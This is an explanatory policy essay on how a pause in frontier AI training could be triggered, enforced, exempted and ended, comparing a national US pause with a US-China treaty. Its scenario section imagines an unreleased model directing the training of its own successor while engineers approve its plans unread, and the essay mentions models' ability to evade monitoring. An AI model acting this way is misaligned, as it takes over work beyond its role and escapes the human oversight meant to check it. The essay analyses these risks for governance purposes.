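First, loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored only 137 against o3's 149.

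Second, a developer could make a model's perplexity worse without making the model any weaker. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable.

Third, a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

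Ivanov also tried to measure how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among 19 models whose weights anyone can download, ability scores at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best such models improved overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which would be useful for pacing but would not be a pause.

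OpenAI's history suggests that the slowdown could be smaller still. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. A rule against going below 0.70 would stop only the second model. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character.

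The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think perplexity limits would help somewhat, but less than other ways of pacing.

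Requiring more than one trigger would reduce false alarms. Suppose each of four measurements has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 70 percent chance of detecting a real danger. If any one of them can start a pause, the chance of a false alarm is 19 percent and the chance of catching the danger is 99 percent. Requiring two lowers these chances to about 1 and 92 percent. The calculation assumes that the measurements fail independently, which they would not if one company supplied all the data. A sensible law might let one warning start an inspection but require two for a pause.

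### What would stop, and who would be exempt?

A pause on training larger models would have to cover reinforcement learning too, because companies could otherwise use it to keep improving the models they have. It would probably also have to cover the use of AI to design new frontier models. Research is harder to include. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects that limits on finished models let better methods accumulate, and that if China stole those methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

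Most proposals would allow existing models, specialised systems and safety research, though safety research can be hard to separate from work on capabilities. Training models on human feedback was partly safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful and helped start the present race. A regulator could give safety projects a fixed amount of compute and forbid companies to use the results in more capable models until the pause ends.

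Military projects are the most dangerous exemption, because a rival cannot easily tell defensive research from an attempt to win.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution. It lets each member keep up to a tonne of the most restricted chemicals for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment, but members must declare the laboratories that make them and allow inspections. An AI pause could similarly allow each country one declared defence laboratory with a small, fixed number of chips. Inspectors would need to check that it studied existing models and did not train stronger ones. The solution is only partial because a laboratory that trained one powerful model could copy it onto thousands of other chips, which is impossible with nerve agent.

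A legislature could impose the same rule in a national pause, but without foreign inspectors, other countries would have little reason to believe it.

### What happens to the chips?

The compute overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause, could be very large. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. If research also cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the same ability would need only a ninth as much compute by the end of the pause. A training run could then use 144 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause.

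Without a pause, developers would have reached that level through several generations of models, and people would have had a chance to find the faults in each one before the next arrived. The danger of an overhang is that developers could skip these steps.

Both growth rates would probably fall during a real pause, because investors would fund fewer data centres and officials might restrict some research. The treaty or law could also limit chip production. If it didn't, the safest way to end the pause would be to raise the compute limit gradually. In this example, the first new run could use only a ninth of the old maximum if it were to be no more powerful than the last run before the pause. If the regulator then let effective compute double every three months, releasing the whole backlog would take about 21 months.

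Idle chips would also tempt companies to resume training. Companies could use the chips to serve customers or run approved safety research, but they could quickly switch them back to training. Plan A would destroy new data centres if its deal collapsed. A pause that left those data centres running would need a less drastic safeguard, such as slow connections between small groups of chips.

### Pause now or save it for later?

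Carlsmith argues that restraint matters most when each new generation of AI needs more safety work than there is time to do. Even if AI systems do most of that work, they still need enough time. He supports "building the brakes", which means creating the option to slow down in case the evidence shows it is necessary. He also warns that a badly timed or badly run attempt to slow down could cause a backlash, concentrate power or let authoritarian governments gain ground.

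People who would prepare for a pause now but start it later think it will be most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when AI can contribute most to safety research. AI models already help with this research. In a test IFP describes, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time. More capable models should help more, and the public may tolerate a pause for only a limited time.

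How much safety research a pause produces depends on when it starts. Suppose a country can pause for only 12 months, and its safety researchers could do 18 months' work in that time with today's AI or 60 months' work with next year's. Waiting would produce more research on average if the chance of stopping in time was above 30 percent. But a government that failed to stop in time could lose much more than research, so it would want far better odds.

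People who want to pause soon doubt that anyone could stop at the right moment, because officials need time to agree on rules and set up inspections, and nobody can be sure how dangerous an unreleased model is. They also believe governments can pause more than once. In their view, an early pause would build the institutions for the next one and show voters that their leaders can control the technology.

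The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June partly answers the first point, since the government acted within hours. But it only stopped people from using two models, which is much simpler than stopping an industry from building new ones. The claim that one pause makes the next easier is also uncertain. Governments learned a lot from the Covid restrictions, but many people came to resent those restrictions, which could make similar ones harder to impose.

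*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against an all-or-nothing pause because the timing is uncertain. An early halt would also stop developers from learning when the dangerous period was coming. The paper proposes controls that governments can adjust, such as a limit that rises at a variable rate or a tax on AI development that changes with the evidence. These would give officials practice before an emergency, but also give companies something to lobby over every few months.

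Those who favor acting early have the stronger case on inspections, reporting rules and legal powers, which take time to set up and are a small burden compared with a halt. The case for stopping all frontier training immediately depends more on how close the danger is and on whether rivals would stop too.

### How would officials punish a breach?

A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. If a forbidden training run is worth $2 billion and inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed $8 billion. At that detection rate, the EU's maximum fine for Anthropic, about $2 billion, would deter only breaches worth less than $500 million. A pause law would also need to let officials seize the resulting model and hold executives personally responsible, because otherwise a company could treat the fine as a business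 expense.

Penalties should be much smaller for honest mistakes than for concealment. A developer that goes slightly over a limit and reports it within a day should face only a small penalty, since harsh punishment would encourage others to hide their errors.

Fines would not deter a government from running a secret programme. Other countries could cut off its supply of chips, but their strongest response would be to restart their own development, so they would have to discover the programme while there was still time to respond.

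### How would a pause end?

The simplest rule is to end the pause on a fixed date, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers could spend the final months preparing huge training runs to start as soon as it ends.

A safety test would tie the end of the pause to the reason for it. Pachocki's example of what such a test might require is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. But a model could pass and still be unsafe. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. A strict test might therefore keep the pause in place for decades, while whatever the companies had ready could pass a loose one.

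Testing would also be harder for an international body. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which just stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step. Inspectors can check that a data centre is off without learning how anyone trains a model. To approve a new model, they would probably need to see methods that its developer wants to keep from foreign rivals.

A vote on whether to end a pause would make someone answerable for the decision, but voters and legislators could tire of a pause that was working or keep one going out of habit. If two countries both had to vote to resume development, either could prolong the pause to protect a temporary advantage.

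The most sensible arrangement would use all three. Lawmakers would have to vote by a set date, independent testers would publish their findings beforehand, and a vote to resume would raise the limit by one step instead of removing it. The law would still have to specify whether the limit stays in place if the vote is tied or never happens. Keeping it would better protect against the risks of AI, while ending it would better protect against a government that wanted to hold on to emergency powers.

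### One alarm, two arrangements

Suppose an evaluator at an American AI company reports that an unreleased model is directing the training of its own successor. For four days it has chosen the data, designed the experiments and restarted failed runs, while engineers approved its plans without reading them. In the national version of this scenario, Congress has given an agency the power to stop training for 30 days. In the international version, the United States and China also have a treaty that places inspectors in both countries. Neither the law nor the treaty exists today.

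The first hours are the same in both cases. By 10 a.m. the agency has ordered the company to preserve its records. By 1 p.m. the agency's staff have confirmed the report, and at 3 p.m. they stop the run and cut the model off from the training computers. The company loses little if stopping the run was a mistake, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the latest one. By evening, the agency is asking every other American developer whether its models are doing the same.

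Under the national law, officials can keep the report secret from Beijing, and might want to, because it reveals how advanced the company is. Under the treaty, they must share it within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and a standard way to report incidents. These would help because Chinese officials might otherwise suspect that Washington had invented the alarm to slow them down.

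On Wednesday, 48 hours after the report, the company's lawyers tell a judge that its engineers were in charge and the model only did routine work. The judge's decision depends on how the law defines "directing". If the definition requires a person to understand and approve each change to the training plan, the company loses. By Friday, the agency has found two more developers with the same problem and stops frontier training across the United States.

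Under the treaty, American and Chinese inspectors spend those days examining the records in a sealed room, and may report only whether the trigger has been met. They agree on Saturday that it has. China's developers stop the following Tuesday, four days after the American ones. The delay matters little if catching up takes months.

After a month, Congress extends the national order for six months just before it expires. By month three, Chinese companies have released better models, and American intelligence agencies disagree about how close they are to the frontier. By month six, researchers have learned why the engineers stopped checking the model's work, and the company has fixed that problem. If the fix is enough, the pause has succeeded. Otherwise, by month 12 in Gan's main example, the president has to choose between restarting anyway, exempting one laboratory and letting China take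 the lead.

The joint pause has more time but also more ways to get stuck. In month one, inspectors find a Chinese data centre using more electricity than its declared work should need. The explanation takes until month three, and some members of Congress never believe it. By month 12, compute has grown, so a cheat could catch up sooner and inspections have to get faster. In month 18, American researchers say they have a reliable way to monitor the next generation of models. Chinese researchers will not approve it without seeing how it works, which the American company refuses to show them. The pause continues, although both governments now want to end it.

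If the alarm came instead from a laboratory in Shanghai, a national law alone might not be enough for the US government ever to hear about it. Under the treaty, the government might hear about it, but only if a Chinese evaluator was willing to report a Chinese company or inspectors found the evidence themselves.

The table scores the two arrangements from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), assuming the law and the treaty are already in force. The scores are rough judgments. Adding them up would be misleading because an emergency stop of a few weeks depends mostly on speed, while a pause of several years depends more on reach and detection.

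| | National pause (United States) | International pause (United States and China) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5: One agency can stop a run the same day | 3: Each government can stop its own companies quickly, but a joint halt needs shared evidence |
| Reach | 2: It covers most leading developers but none in China | 4: It covers both leading countries, though not hidden projects or every outsider |
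| Checks against abuse | 2: Courts and legislators can intervene, but a president can classify the evidence and exempt a favoured laboratory | 3: Rival inspectors would look for secret laboratories, but would not protect citizens from their own government |
| Detection of cheating | 2: Officials can inspect American companies but need spies and satellites to follow foreign ones | 3: Inspectors can check declared sites in both countries but could miss a hidden one |
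| Exit | 3: One government can end it quickly, but pressure from China may make it do so too early | 2: Either country can block a safe restart, or leave and bring the pause down |
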